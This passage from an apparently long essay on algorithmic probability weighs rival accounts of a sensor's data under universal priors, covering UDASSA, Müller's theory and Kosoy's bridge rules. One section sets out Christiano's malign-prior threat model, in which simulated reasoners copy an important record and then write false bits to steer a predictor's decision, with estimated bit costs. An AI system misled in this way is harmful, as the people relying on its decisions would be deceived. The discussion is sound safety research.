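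$$60 + \Bigl(-\log_2 \frac{k}{1{,}024}\Bigr) \text{ bits.}$$

The location cost is therefore minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of cells that match the record. The table shows how this cost grows if the other cells match as often as coin tosses would.

| Bits recorded | Cells that match | Location cost | Ring hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | about 33 | 5.0 | 65.0 |
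| 10 | about 2 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 70 |

From the first ten or so bits, the observer mostly learns which cell the sensor is over. We can count this information as an address in the program or as part of the data's code length under a theory that puts the sensor over a random cell. The total length is the same either way.

Suppose the world starts with four black cells, 256 places apart. The pattern then repeats four times around the ring, so each cell is always the same colour as three others. The number of matching cells never falls below four, so the location cost stops rising at 8 bits. If this world program also takes 60 bits, the hypothesis takes 68, and the observer should give each of the four cells a probability of one quarter.

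Extra copies of the observer add weight to a world only if they increase the share of matching places. A ring of 256 cells with one black cell at the start produces the same stream with no copies at all, and its addresses have eight digits. Making this world four times as large and putting four copies in it leaves its weight unchanged.

The result also depends on what the address selects from. Suppose the world program puts sensors over some of the cells, and the extraction program selects from a numbered list of sensors instead of a list of cells. With one sensor, the extraction program needs no address. With four sensors over twin cells, each address takes 2 bits, so the four programs together weigh as much as the single one. Copies therefore don't change the total weight, whereas in a list of cells each additional copy adds weight.

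### What it takes to pick out a real camera

An address is only one kind of extraction program. Adding up all the extraction programs that produce the record $x$ from the world $u$ gives the general formula for the cost of extraction:

$$-\log_2 \sum_{s\,:\,U(s,u)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(s)}.$$

In the ring, this reduces to the share of matching cells because we defined $U$ to read the ten digits after the world program as a cell number. A real universe has no numbered cameras, so extraction could take well over Hutter's 111 bits.

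Hutter's figures leave out the bits needed to define a star, a planet and a person. The extraction program has to recognise stars in a file that describes particles or fields before it can number them by date, and then it has to recognise a planet and a person. Hutter suggests using coordinates instead, which he says would take more bits but still very few. The visible universe is about $9 \times 10^{26}$ metres across and 14 billion years old. Locating one cubic millimetre in it to the nearest millisecond takes about 100 bits for each of the three directions and 69 for the time, or about 370 bits.

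Coordinates specify only where the camera is at one moment. The Earth travels about 30 metres around the Sun in a millisecond, so the program also needs a rule for following the camera. The program then has to specify how the camera's physical state becomes a file, through the order of the pixels, the number of frames per second and the voltage that counts as a 1. Hutter includes this in the observer's perception ability and gives no figure for it.

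A program can save some of these bits by reading the voltage in the camera's cable, which removes the need to define a camera. It could also use the beginning of the record as an address, searching the universe for a place where a cable carries those bits and reading on from there. With $2^{370}$ combinations of place and time to search, 400 recorded bits would leave about a one in a billion chance of an accidental match, if the bits elsewhere behave like coin tosses. These 400 bits replace the coordinates, but the program still needs the rules for following and reading the cable.

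Nobody has written such an extraction program, but I would expect it to take thousands of bits rather than hundreds. That is small compared with 160,000 bits, but not compared with 16,000. The uncertainty matters less when we compare two theories of physics that can share an extraction program, because the program's length then cancels. It matters a great deal if one theory has no external world, or has a world in which the camera is much easier to find.

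### Bridge hypotheses

In research on how an AI system should reason about its own hardware, a *bridge hypothesis* is a claim about how physical states correspond to an observer's data. An extraction program is a bridge hypothesis written as code. It can often do part of the computation that the physics would otherwise do, or vice versa.

Suppose the sensor moves one cell to the right at every tick. We can describe this motion in the extraction program, or we can keep the sensor still and let the whole ring slide to the left, so that a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the two cells to its right. The two descriptions use different laws of physics but produce the same record. The second moves the bits that describe the motion from the extraction program into the laws. The choice between a moving Earth and a moving sky was partly of this kind.

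The lengths of both the world program and the extraction program therefore have to count. If only the world program's length counted, the best theory would be a world of permanently white cells, with the record stored in the extraction program. If only the extraction program's length counted, the best theory would be a world that consists of the record, with a trivial extraction program. Either kind of theory could be made to fit any record, so neither would predict anything.

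The total length may not settle what the world is like, even when it includes both the description of the world and the observer's location in it. Swapping black and white turns Rule 30 into Rule 135, which belongs to the same family. A ring that follows Rule 135, starts with one white cell and has a sensor that writes 1 for white produces the same stream as the original. The two hypotheses have about the same length and always make the same predictions, so the observer can't learn what colour the cells are.

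An observer whose link is fixed in advance avoids this uncertainty but draws false conclusions once the link changes. Suppose someone replaces the sensor at tick 5,000 with one that writes 1 for white. An observer who can revise the extraction program needs to add the tick number, which takes 19 bits in the delta code, and an instruction to swap 0 and 1. If the program can't be revised, the observer must conclude that every cell in the ring changed colour at tick 5,000 and that the ring has followed a different rule ever since.

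A harder problem arises when the record ends, because a program that reads cell 417 carries on reading it whether or not a sensor is there. Hutter pads the record of a finite-lived observer with zeros, but the extraction program needs extra bits to recognise that the observer is gone and switch to zeros. No record from a working sensor can raise the weight of this longer program relative to the one that simply reads on. The observer will therefore expect the stream to continue even while watching something fall towards the sensor. This could be dangerous in an AI agent, because an agent that never expects its record to end has no reason to protect its hardware.

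### UDASSA: weighing moments of observation

Hutter's observer has a single file that grows throughout life. The computer engineer Wei Dai had earlier proposed weighing separate instants of experience. In *possibilities for I and Q*, posted to an email list about the idea that all possible worlds exist, Dai (1998) gives every bit string that represents such an instant a probability proportional to the string's universal prior. Finney (2005) gave the list's fullest summary of the idea in *UD + ASSA*. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano apparently arrived at the same idea independently in 2011.

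UDASSA stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is the algorithmic probability $m$. *Summary of UDASSA*, a web version of Finney's post, defines an observer-moment as a piece of conscious experience too short to contain a perceptible change. We encode the moment as a bit string $x$, for example from a complete brain scan, and give it weight $m(x)$. The self-selection assumption is that you should regard your present moment as drawn at random from all observer-moments according to these weights.

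Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of moments like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. He thinks each part can be short compared with a program that has all the information about one observer built in. The two parts correspond to Hutter's pair of programs, except that the extraction program now outputs one moment and has to specify its time. The wiki page suggests that finding a person once and following them through life may take a shorter program than locating every moment from scratch.

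A common alternative is to weigh worlds by program length and then treat all observers within a world as equally likely. This fails if the world contains infinitely many copies of the observer, because each copy's equal share would have to be zero. UDASSA gives each copy a weight that depends on its address, and the weights have a finite sum. Suppose identical observers live in an endless row of numbered rooms, and the extraction program writes the room number in the gamma code. Room 1 gets half of the world's weight, rooms 2 and 3 get an eighth each, and room 1,000 gets $2^{-19}$. The rooms' weights add up to exactly the weight of the world program.

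The drawback is that observers with identical experiences have unequal weights. According to the wiki page, if one person's address is $k$ bits shorter than another's, that person has $2^k$ times as much weight, and your own weight may change as you walk through a park. This can lead to odd bets. Suppose you wake up in either room 1 or room 2, and an identical observer wakes up in the other. Under the gamma code, the odds are four to one that you are in room 1. A bet that wins \$1 in room 1 and loses \$3 in room 2 is then worth 20 cents to you on average, so you should accept it. The other observer reasons the same way, so you both accept and together lose \$2 every time.

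Some inequality is unavoidable with infinitely many rooms, but in a finite world it can be much milder. If there are 1,024 rooms, the extraction program can use ten-bit addresses, which give every room a weight of $2^{-10}$. The sum still includes programs that use the gamma code. If they need 12 extra bits to set up the code, they add $2^{-13}$ to the weight of room 1, giving it an advantage of one eighth instead of a factor of four. Whether the inequality is negligible or absurd therefore depends on details of the machine.

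### Copies, bets and the next moment

The same details determine what UDASSA implies about Sleeping Beauty, a standard puzzle about self-location. Experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how probable is heads? If all three possible wakings have addresses of the same length, the answer is one third. But if one bit specifies how the coin landed and a second bit, needed only for tails, specifies which waking it is, each tails waking gets half the weight of the heads waking, and the answer is one half. The wiki page leaves open which answer is right.

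Dai eventually gave up the self-selection assumption because of what it implies about copies. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded your brain into a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and your family gets financial support if you are right. Across the ten equally likely outcomes there are 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the outcome where the die landed on 0. The assumption therefore gives 0 a probability of 0.91. But Dai would still guess that it didn't land on 0, because his family would then get the support in nine outcomes out of ten.

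Finney replied that the game doesn't discredit the probability. He argued that if the copies had lived apart for a few days, almost everyone would find it compelling that they were probably among the 91, yet they would still bet the other way for their family's sake. Dai agreed about the bet but asked why anyone then needs the probability. He prefers to directly weigh the outcomes he cares about. I think Finney is right that a belief about where you are can be correct even if it is irrelevant to a particular bet, but Dai's question is still a good one for anyone who wants to use the theory to make decisions.

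A commenter on *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a repost of Dai's messages, disputes the figure of 0.91, arguing that it takes about $\log_2 90$, or 6.5, extra bits to specify which clone you are. The clones then share the weight that one copy would have had, and the probability stays at 0.1. The same disagreement arose with the list of cells and the list of sensors. An address that selects from all places in the computer gives 0.91, and one that selects from the copies gives 0.1. Another entry titled *UDASSA*, last edited by Christopher King in 2023, offers some reassurance. The likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other sampling rule has a bound that depends only on the other rule's complexity, because the mixture already contains that rule as one way to write the extraction program.

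UDASSA also doesn't predict what you will experience next. In his 1998 message, Dai put off the theory of identity needed to calculate the probability of "I will observe X". He argued that such probabilities aren't testable predictions, since he has information only about his present experience and his memories. He later counted the lack of expectations about one's own future among UDASSA's unsolved problems.

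Suppose a scientist copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. You could put your probability of being the original the day after tomorrow at one half, because today's copying has two outcomes, or at one third, because there will be three of you. UDASSA doesn't settle which is right, because it gives a weight to each of the three later moments but has no rule that connects any of them to your present moment.

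Hutter's version does make such predictions, because its extraction program outputs a whole stream. The observer can divide $M(xb)$ by $M(x)$ as before, and programs that follow different successors contribute to different continuations $b$. If the program specifies a branch each time the person is copied, the addresses are 0 for the original, 10 for the first copy and 11 for the second, which gives the original a probability of one half. If it uses addresses of equal length for the three people at the end, the probability is one third. To know which probability the stream gives, we would have to know which way of following a person is shorter on $U$.

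### Doubts about the two-part program

Finney suspects that the heaviest programs first create a universe and then select the observer. This is plausible, but he compares them only with programs that have the observer built in, and there may be other ways to generate the same bits. The part that creates the universe and the part that selects the observer could also be so interdependent that we can't separate their lengths. For instance, the second part might reuse the digits of the first as coordinates, which would give an observer at those coordinates an unusually short address.

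Neither possibility invalidates the general method. $M$ counts every program whose output begins with the record, whatever its structure, and the length of a two-part program is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. But we can no longer analyse the number of bits needed to locate the observer on its own. If the shortest program has no separate extraction part, we can't hold the physics fixed and ask which observer has the shortest address.

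A second doubt concerns why we are observers at all. An extraction program that reports the state of one particle looks much simpler than one that picks out a camera or a brain, so UDASSA seems to predict that we should find ourselves with a particle's data. Finney says that we should compare only information objects similar to ourselves in nature and complexity. The camera's observer can apply a more precise rule and keep only the programs that match the record. A particle's history won't match a year of video, however easy it is to extract. This makes the comparison between the remaining programs sound, but it doesn't explain why there is a video to match.

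The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody knows the shortest extraction program for any realistic observer. In questions about copies, changing one bit in an address can move the answer from one third to one half, and our guesses about extraction programs are uncertain by hundreds or thousands of bits. Someone who already favours one third can always imagine an extraction program that yields it. Two theories of physics can share an extraction program, but questions about which copy we are depend entirely on comparing extraction programs.

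## Comparing rival accounts of one sensor's data

To compare rival hypotheses about one record, it helps to put all their bits in a table with the same four entries for each.

| Entry | What its bits specify |
|---|---|
| World | the environment |
| Location | where the sensor is and how its state becomes a stream |
| Sensor faults | how the sensor departs from a correct reading |
| Data cost | the record, given everything above |

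This method counts the same bits as Hutter's length principle, but it separates the extraction program's bits for location from its bits for sensor faults. This shows how much of a theory's success depends on blaming the sensor.

We write every hypothesis for the same machine in self-delimiting code, fill in the four entries and add them up.

### A sensor that misreads one tick in ten

Suppose the sensor on the ring misreads its cell one tick in ten, at random. The world still takes 60 bits and the location 10. Five more digits pick the error rate from a list of 32 rates that includes one in ten. (Earlier we allowed 10 bits for the noise, which would delay the crossover below by about nine ticks.)

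As before, a hypothesis that is right nine times in ten has an average data cost of 0.469 bits per tick. After $n$ ticks, the expected totals are

$$\text{ring: } 75 + 0.469\,n, \qquad \text{coin: } 20 + n.$$

They are equal when $n = 55/0.531 \approx 103.6$, so the ring overtakes the coin after about 104 ticks, compared with 50 with a perfect sensor.

The actual crossover depends on how many misreadings occur. We expect about 10 in the first 104 ticks, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. Each additional misreading adds $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits to the data's code length, so three more than expected would delay the crossover by about 18 ticks.

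The next table shows several hypotheses after 1,000 ticks, 100 of which were misreadings.

| Hypothesis | World | Location | Faults | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Ring, perfect sensor | 60 | 10 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Ring, misreads 1 in 10 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 469 | 544 |
| Ring, misreads 1 in 5 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 522 | 597 |
| Ring, misreads 1 in 2 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,075 |
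| Ring, list of misread ticks | 60 | 10 | 492 | 0 | 562 |

A sensor that is wrong half the time produces readings as random as coin tosses, whatever world it is in. If someone defends a false theory by blaming the sensor, their account therefore needs as many bits to encode the data as the coin-toss account, plus the bits to describe a world that doesn't help predict the readings. In this table the difference is 55 bits.

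The last hypothesis lists the misread ticks instead of giving them a probability. There are about $2^{464.4}$ ways to choose 100 ticks from 1,000, so a number identifying the right one takes 465 bits. The numbers 1,000 and 100 take another 16 and 11 bits in the delta code. Leaving aside the bits for the instruction, moving the misreadings from the data entry to the faults entry changes the total by only 18 bits. But the list ends at tick 1,000, after which the program treats the sensor as perfect, so the next misreading refutes the hypothesis.

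The record can also help distinguish a fault in the sensor from one in the world. If the sensor misreads a cell, the ring is unaffected, and the next correct reading fits the original pattern. If the cell itself changes colour, Rule 30 always changes its right-hand neighbour at the next tick. The disturbance spreads from there, and the record will usually soon depart from the original pattern for good.

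### Hypotheses that differ only in the future

Another hypothesis about the perfect sensor is that someone covers it at tick 1,000, after which it records only zeros. Until then, this hypothesis predicts the same bits as the ordinary one. The date takes 16 bits in the delta code, so the covered-sensor hypothesis has 1/65,536 of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, ignoring the bits needed for the instruction to write zeros. As with the ring that turns white, no observation before the date can change that ratio.

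Past data do count against a hypothesis that gives the covering a fixed chance per tick. If the chance is one in 1,000, each uneventful tick has probability 0.999, and after 10,000 of them the hypothesis has lost about 14 bits relative to one with no covering.

Suppose the instruction takes 8 bits. The delta code's weights for all possible dates add up to 1, so the covered-sensor hypotheses together start with 1/256 of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. Each uneventful tick rules out one of them. The table shows how much weight remains with the delta code, and how much would remain with the gamma code.

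| Uneventful ticks | Remaining weight, delta code | Remaining weight, gamma code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| 1,023 | about 1/2,500 | 1/262,144 |
| 1,048,575 | about 1/4,900 | about 1/268 million |

Making the record a thousand times as long only halves the remaining weight with the delta code, but divides it by about a thousand with the gamma code. The probability that something will eventually cover the sensor therefore depends heavily on how programs encode large numbers. $M$ includes programs that use either code, and after a long record most of the remaining weight belongs to those that use codes like delta, which give large numbers more weight.

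If the stream does turn to zeros at tick 1,000, there may be a cover, or the whole ring may have turned white. The second hypothesis also needs a date and a short instruction, and while the zeros continue, the data take the same number of bits to encode under either one. If the stream later resumes exactly where the original ring would have been, a cover that someone has removed is the shorter explanation, because a ring that turned white would somehow have to preserve the pattern it would otherwise have had.

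In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) interviews the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy about a case in which someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel turns black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds as long as some pixel isn't black, but a constant of nature changes as soon as they all are. Filan remarks that the constant could even change to a simpler number. Physicists would dismiss this hypothesis at once, because the laws of nature don't depend on one camera. Kosoy complains that a system whose hypotheses describe its own data would not dismiss it, because "all pixels are black" is a very short condition on those data.

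A world program that changes the laws when a certain camera goes dark has to contain the means of finding that camera, which could take thousands of bits. But a program that generates both the world and the record already locates the camera in its extraction part. It can check its own output for a run of zeros and then change the laws, which adds perhaps 30 bits. This shortcut isn't available in Hutter's pairs, where the world program runs without access to the extraction program, but $M$ includes it because $M$ includes programs of every structure. The camera's data can't refute this hypothesis if the constant changes back when the towel comes off, because the covered camera records black whether or not the constant has changed.

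### Müller's theory without a world

Unlike the world and location entries, the theory in *Law without law* (Müller 2019) does not start by assuming an external world. Its basic object is an *observer state*, a finite bit string that contains everything an observer currently perceives and remembers, consciously or not. Müller roughly pictures it as a scan of all the information in a brain at one moment. Every finite bit string counts as the state of some conceivable observer, though hardly any resemble a human's.

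Müller's single postulate is that a conditional form of algorithmic probability gives the chance $\mathbf{P}(y \mid x)$ that an observer in state $x$ will move next to state $y$. Nothing outside $x$ affects this chance, which is high if a rational outsider who knew everything in $x$ would predict $y$, and is generally higher the more $x$ helps to compress $y$.

Müller insists that the probabilities in his theory are chances, not beliefs. In his example, an insect about to crawl over the edge of a table has a high chance of entering a state in which it experiences falling, even if it cannot expect anything. In Solomonoff's theory, the weights instead measure how strongly an observer should believe in each program.

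Müller proves from the postulate that, in the long run, observers' experience will look to them as if it came from an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. On this account, the world is a summary of regularities in the observer's states, with nothing more fundamental behind it. Müller assumes the disputed preference for short programs rather than deriving it from anything more basic. He argues that if the postulate makes successful predictions in ordinary physics, we have more reason to trust it in cases that nobody can test directly.

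One such case is the Boltzmann brain problem. Some cosmological models imply that random thermal fluctuations will produce enormous numbers of brains, including many with your exact present memories. If these outnumber the brains that evolved on planets, simple counting suggests you are probably a fluctuation and about to dissolve. In Müller's theory, a fluctuation with your memories is in the same state $x$ as you are, and the chance of each next state depends only on $x$, so the number of fluctuations does not affect it. Cosmologists who accepted this could no longer reject a model merely because it contains too many Boltzmann brains.

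How reassuring this is depends on the program lengths. Suppose that, given $x$, a continuation in which the room stays as it is takes 300 fewer bits than one in which everything falls apart. The stable continuation is then about $2^{300}$ times as probable. However, specifying the date on which the sensor is covered took only about 16 extra bits, and a simple interruption of experience might take similarly few.

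The theory treats simulated people in the same way. Suppose someone knows that technicians will put her to sleep, scan her and simulate her on a computer. Let $x$ be her state while she knows this and is still awake, and let $y$ be the state she would have at the first moment of the simulation. Müller assumes that she has an objective chance $\mathbf{P}(y \mid x)$ of waking up in the simulation, and that it can be found by estimating the complexity of the simulated states. Running the same simulation on a thousand computers would therefore not raise the chance. In UDASSA, by contrast, extra copies can add weight if the address selects from places in the world.

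Some of the consequences of Müller's theory are hard to believe. He argues that in extreme situations the chances that govern an observer's experience can differ from those a physicist would calculate for the same body. He calls a being for which this happens a "probabilistic zombie". Another consequence is "subjective immortality", which follows because the postulate gives every state a next state, so the observer's own sequence may continue after a death that others witness. An observer who uses $M$ also expects the record to continue, and we could treat that as a defect of the prediction method, but in Müller's theory it is a claim about what will happen.

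In *Algorithmic idealism*, the slides for a 2026 talk, Müller also argues that the usual method of prediction is sometimes unavailable. That method, which corresponds to the first two entries of the ledger, is to find your location in the world, model how the world evolves, and calculate the probabilities of your own observations. Müller's *Restriction A* is the claim that, for some experiments, physical theories do not or cannot give a joint probability distribution for what all the agents will observe.

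In one of his examples, a machine duplicates a person named Freya inside a closed laboratory, and the two copies stand on opposite sides of the room. Wigner, who is outside and doesn't know about the duplication, asks which side she is on, and the machine destroys whichever copy answers more slowly. Wigner would normally treat Freya's observation as a random variable with one of two values. But while two Freyas exist, that variable has no single observation to describe, so "the probability that Freya sees the left side" has no definite meaning. We can use physics to work out where both bodies are and still not know what Freya should have expected to see beforehand.

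With several agents, the failure is less complete. Each agent may predict its own observations well, but nobody can derive all the agents' predictions from one distribution over facts about the world. Müller's examples of this come from quantum theory.

The duplication case is a good argument that the accounting needs a rule for following an observer, which we found missing from UDASSA. But it does not show that the rule must be algorithmic probability, since one could instead keep the external world and add a rule about copies to the extraction program.

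### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The location entry has another consequence, which has worried some AI safety researchers. One of them, Paul Christiano, argues that much of the weight in a universal prior such as $M$ could belong to programs whose output intelligent beings have chosen in order to influence us. People call such a prior *malign*.

The argument starts from the fact that a short program can generate a world in which life evolves. Given enough time, some of its inhabitants may work out their physics and notice that a very short program could simulate it on some kind of computer. They may conclude that universal priors give their world a high weight, and that people elsewhere might use such a prior to make important decisions.

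These reasoners then look for a place in their world that a short extraction program is likely to read. Christiano's suggestions include the highest-energy events in the universe and patterns of star-sized clumps of matter. The reasoners use that place to write the record of a sensor on which somebody's important decision depends. A program that generates their world and reads that place then becomes an observer-relevant program for that sensor.

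The reasoners keep the copy accurate until the decisive tick, then write whatever bits will make the observer act as they want. The program doesn't need an instruction to deceive, because the reasoners inside it choose to deceive.

We can follow Christiano and compare, in bits, two ways of reading an output from the same physics, so that the world entry cancels. The figures in the table are invented, except for the 7 bits for a 1% chance that the reasoners make the attempt, which Christiano also counts.

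| Entry | Ordinary account | Reasoners' account |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3,000 | 300 |
| Start time | 70 | 110 |
| Whether the reasoners try | 0 | 7 |
| Which sensor they copy | 0 | 50 |
| Data cost so far | 0 | 0 |
| Total, without the world | 3,070 | 467 |

The reasoners design their signal to be easy for an extraction program to find and read, which no one did for ordinary cameras. They also have to pick out our sensor, and 50 bits is enough to specify one of about $10^{15}$ important sensors.

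With these numbers, the reasoners' account leads by 2,603 bits, so the observer is almost certain that the stream will continue as they choose. That prediction fails at the decisive tick, with a log loss of about 2,603 bits. The bounds on total loss allow this. If the physics takes 16,000 bits, the loss over the whole stream can't exceed about 19,000 bits, but most of it could occur at the few ticks that matter most. The failure rules out the reasoners' program, but this comes too late if the observer has already done something irreversible.

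The reasoners might also live in a world whose physics has a much shorter description than ours. That shortens the world entry, but they then have to choose our universe as well as our sensor. If they choose among universes according to each one's prior weight, most of the bits needed to specify our physics are counted under "which sensor they copy" instead. The total gets shorter only because they ignore universes where nobody makes important decisions.

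### Late starts and outputs that nobody can see

The late appearance of intelligent beings in their world's history only slightly reduces the reasoners' advantage, because an account based on a real camera must also specify when to start reading. The camera's record begins billions of years after the start of the universe, and a history a trillion times as long adds only 40 bits to the start time, which is the difference in the table. The program could even avoid specifying a start time by waiting for a signal that never occurs naturally.

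The essay *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises a more serious objection, denying that such programs make up most of the prior. It models a world as activity on the work tapes of a Turing machine, which writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The inhabitants can't see the output tape, and nothing written there affects them. For every machine that writes a 1 at some step, an equally simple one writes a 0.

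In the discussion after the essay, its author quantifies this ignorance. Suppose the machine has 80 instructions for the output tape, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. Inhabitants who knew everything else about the machine would still face $3^{80}$ equally probable output rules, and specifying the right one would take about 127 bits. A beacon that they find conspicuous is no more likely to determine the output than anything else in their world.

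Christiano replies that the same uncertainty applies to the ordinary account. Swapping 0 and 1 halves the weight of both the rule that reads a camera and the rule that reads a beacon, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He also points out that none of those $3^{80}$ rules would read a file on a camera's hard drive. Doing that takes many more instructions, and the reasoners only have to find something that takes fewer. They can ignore outputs beyond their control and try many of the others at once.

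Christiano's reply on the location entry seems right, because a signal designed to be found should take fewer bits to find than an ordinary camera. The essay's other objections, which concern whether anyone would send such a signal, are harder to dismiss.

The essay argues that sensible reasoners wouldn't use resources on a wild guess about an output they will never see. They might also believe that someone is running their world only as long as its output matches some real data, so writing a false bit would end their world. Christiano answers that nobody needs to run their world, since the prior is a mathematical object that people merely reason about. He adds that a small chance of trying is enough. If the reasoners' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary account, they have 99.9% of the total, and halving their chance of trying only reduces this to 99.8%.

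That reply works only if the lead is large to begin with. It also assumes that the reasoners care about worlds like ours and expect their choices to affect what our observer predicts. Christiano says the reasoners' motivation is his main uncertainty about the wider argument.

### A direct program for important records

The essay also proposes a rival to the reasoners' program. The reasoners' advantage comes partly from copying only sensors on which important decisions depend. A program could instead search through worlds for such sensors directly and output their records. It would get the same saving, but it would have no inhabitants to change the record later.

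The author guesses how many bits each route would take. "Betray" here means writing false bits at the decisive moment.

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has written no output before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a controllable output correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important records | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray | 5 | 1–12 |
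| Total for the reasoners | 96 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

According to the best guesses, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, which gives it about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times the reasoners' weight. In reply to Christiano's objections, the author lowers the guess for a controllable output from 40 bits to 25. The direct program is then 51 bits shorter, which would still make betrayal negligible.

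The ranges are a reason not to rely on these figures. Each is a 50% range for what the author's best guess would be after another hour of thought, not for the true length. Even so, the low ends of the reasoners' five entries add up to 47 bits, while the high end for the direct program is 100 bits, so the order can change without any entry leaving its range.

Christiano objects to the comparison itself. He argues that if a program can search through worlds for important sensors, a simpler one can probably search for a kind of pattern that reasoners are able to make. Reasoners would make that pattern and wouldn't need to guess which place in their world the machine reads. The essay's author expects the two search programs to be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano also notes that 20 bits for the two decisions means only about one civilisation in a million would make the attempt, which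 he finds surprisingly low but not indefensible.

### Predicting a prior that nobody can compute

The reasoners live in a computable world, but $M$ is not computable. They can't simulate someone who uses $M$ and see what that person decides, so it isn't obvious how they could know which bits to write.

The reasoners could instead study someone who uses a computable approximation, but this has two difficulties. First, a practical approximation has to stop running programs that take too long, and a program that evolves a whole civilisation before it outputs anything useful takes extremely long. The approximation would probably never reach the reasoners' output, so they would have no influence on it. Second, if the approximation is powerful enough to run the reasoners' world, a complete simulation of its user would contain a simulation of the reasoners themselves. This inner copy would run more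 slowly than the original, so by the time it had written any bits, it would be too late for the reasoners to choose them.

However, it is possible to learn about a computation without running it. Mathematicians prove theorems about $M$ without being able to calculate its values, and someone can predict that a government will prefer a certain kind of advice without simulating every official. The reasoners need only a rough idea of what the user of a prior will count as evidence. Christiano's version of the argument assumes that the people who use the prior also reason about it abstractly and don't run the programs.

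The objection therefore narrows the requirement to reasoners who are too weak to compute the prior but strong enough to predict how people will use it, in enough detail to choose particular bits. This is possible in principle, but for a real camera they would have to exactly reproduce a long record before the decisive tick, and one wrong bit would remove their program from the comparison.

### Whether the fault lies in the location entry

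In Filan's interview, Kosoy traces many problems to bridge hypotheses, which she calls bridge rules. Physicists prefer simple theories, but the translation from quantum fields to the pixels of a camera is complicated. If a preference for simplicity was the reason for trusting the method, it is suspicious that the complete hypothesis is so complicated.

This diagnosis fits the malign argument well. Without the location entry, the ordinary account in our table takes 70 bits and the reasoners' account takes 167. The reasoners' lead of 2,603 bits becomes a 97-bit lead for the ordinary account.

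In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel's alternative, a hypothesis describes the world without reference to any observer. An agent that knows its own source code searches this world for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there, so the hypothesis needs no separate rule to connect the physics to the agent's data.

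(The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns uncertainty. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action whose worst expected result within that set is best.)

This would remove much of the reasoners' advantage, but perhaps not all. They could run a copy of the agent's code and feed it any inputs they like, so the agent would find its code running in their world too. The method also needs a criterion for when a physical process is running a given program. And a camera on a tripod has no source code to search for, so the method applies to agents and not to records as such.

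One can also defend $M$ by arguing that it needs no repair. If simple worlds full of copied records really are probable, an observer should take them seriously, however surprising that conclusion is.

But this defence overlooks the observer's knowledge that whoever makes predictions about a world is part of a world, and runs on a brain or a computer there. $M$ gives no extra weight to streams that reach a predictor over streams from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the ordinary account needs extra bits to specify that the stream comes from a sensor connected to a predictor. The reasoners copy only streams that somebody uses for predictions, so their account doesn't need those bits. This unfair advantage makes the malign argument more credible for $M$ than for an observer who takes the information into account from the start.

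Correcting the mistake would reduce the ordinary account's disadvantage by some bits, perhaps enough to put it ahead. The reasoners' lead should also shrink with experience. They have to betray at a particular moment, and few moments are easy to describe. Fewer than 1,024 have descriptions shorter than ten bits. Every important decision that passes without a betrayal rules out the programs that would have interfered with it. As with the covered sensor, however, the programs that wait for a later decision remain, and their weight may decline very slowly.

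### Entries without an estimate

The most important entry in our table is the number of bits needed to locate a real camera, and neither Christiano nor his critic estimates it. In the discussion, Christiano uses a placeholder that he calls arbitrary, and our figure of 3,000 bits is no better supported. That number has to be compared with the length of the shortest rule that reads a signal under a civilisation's control. The only figure for that length is the critic's guess of 25 to 40 bits, which also covers the reasoners' luck in choosing the signal.

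The number of sensors the reasoners would copy and the chance that they would try are even harder to estimate, because they depend on what unknown beings want. Together, these two entries may come to less than a hundred bits. They decide the result if the two location entries differ by only a few dozen bits, but errors in them hardly matter if that difference is in the thousands.

A programmer could start measuring the location entries in a small artificial world. Christiano illustrates his argument with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid that can contain complicated machines. The programmer could build a simple recording device there and write the shortest program they can to read its memory, then do the same for a pattern designed to be easy to find. Both lengths would be upper bounds, but they would come from actual programs.

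## Working with computable approximations

No algorithm can compute $K$ or $M$, so a programmer looking for the shortest way to read a device has to stop at some point, and so does an observer adding up programs to predict the next bit. Every usable method therefore uses a computable substitute, which leaves out or penalises some programs that might be right.

### Capping program length and running time

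The most direct method ignores long programs and stops slow ones. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define a capped version of $M$,

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs of at most $L$ bits that output $x$ within $s$ steps, and $x$ has at most $n$ symbols. A computer can finish this sum, and its value approaches $M(x)$ from below as the caps grow.

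A program within the caps keeps its full weight, and the bound on total loss relative to that program still holds. Exceeding either cap reduces a program's weight to zero, however well it predicts. With $L = 64$, the 70-bit ring program is excluded. The cap on steps can be just as restrictive. The ring program computes about 1,024 rows of 1,024 cells before it outputs its first bit. That takes about a million steps if each cell takes one, and Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped their programs after 1,000 steps.

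A cap on length also affects the coin hypothesis, because the copying program with the record attached takes $20 + n$ bits and so exceeds a 64-bit cap after 44 recorded bits. An observer can avoid this by capping only the text of each probabilistic hypothesis, not the number of bits that encode the data.

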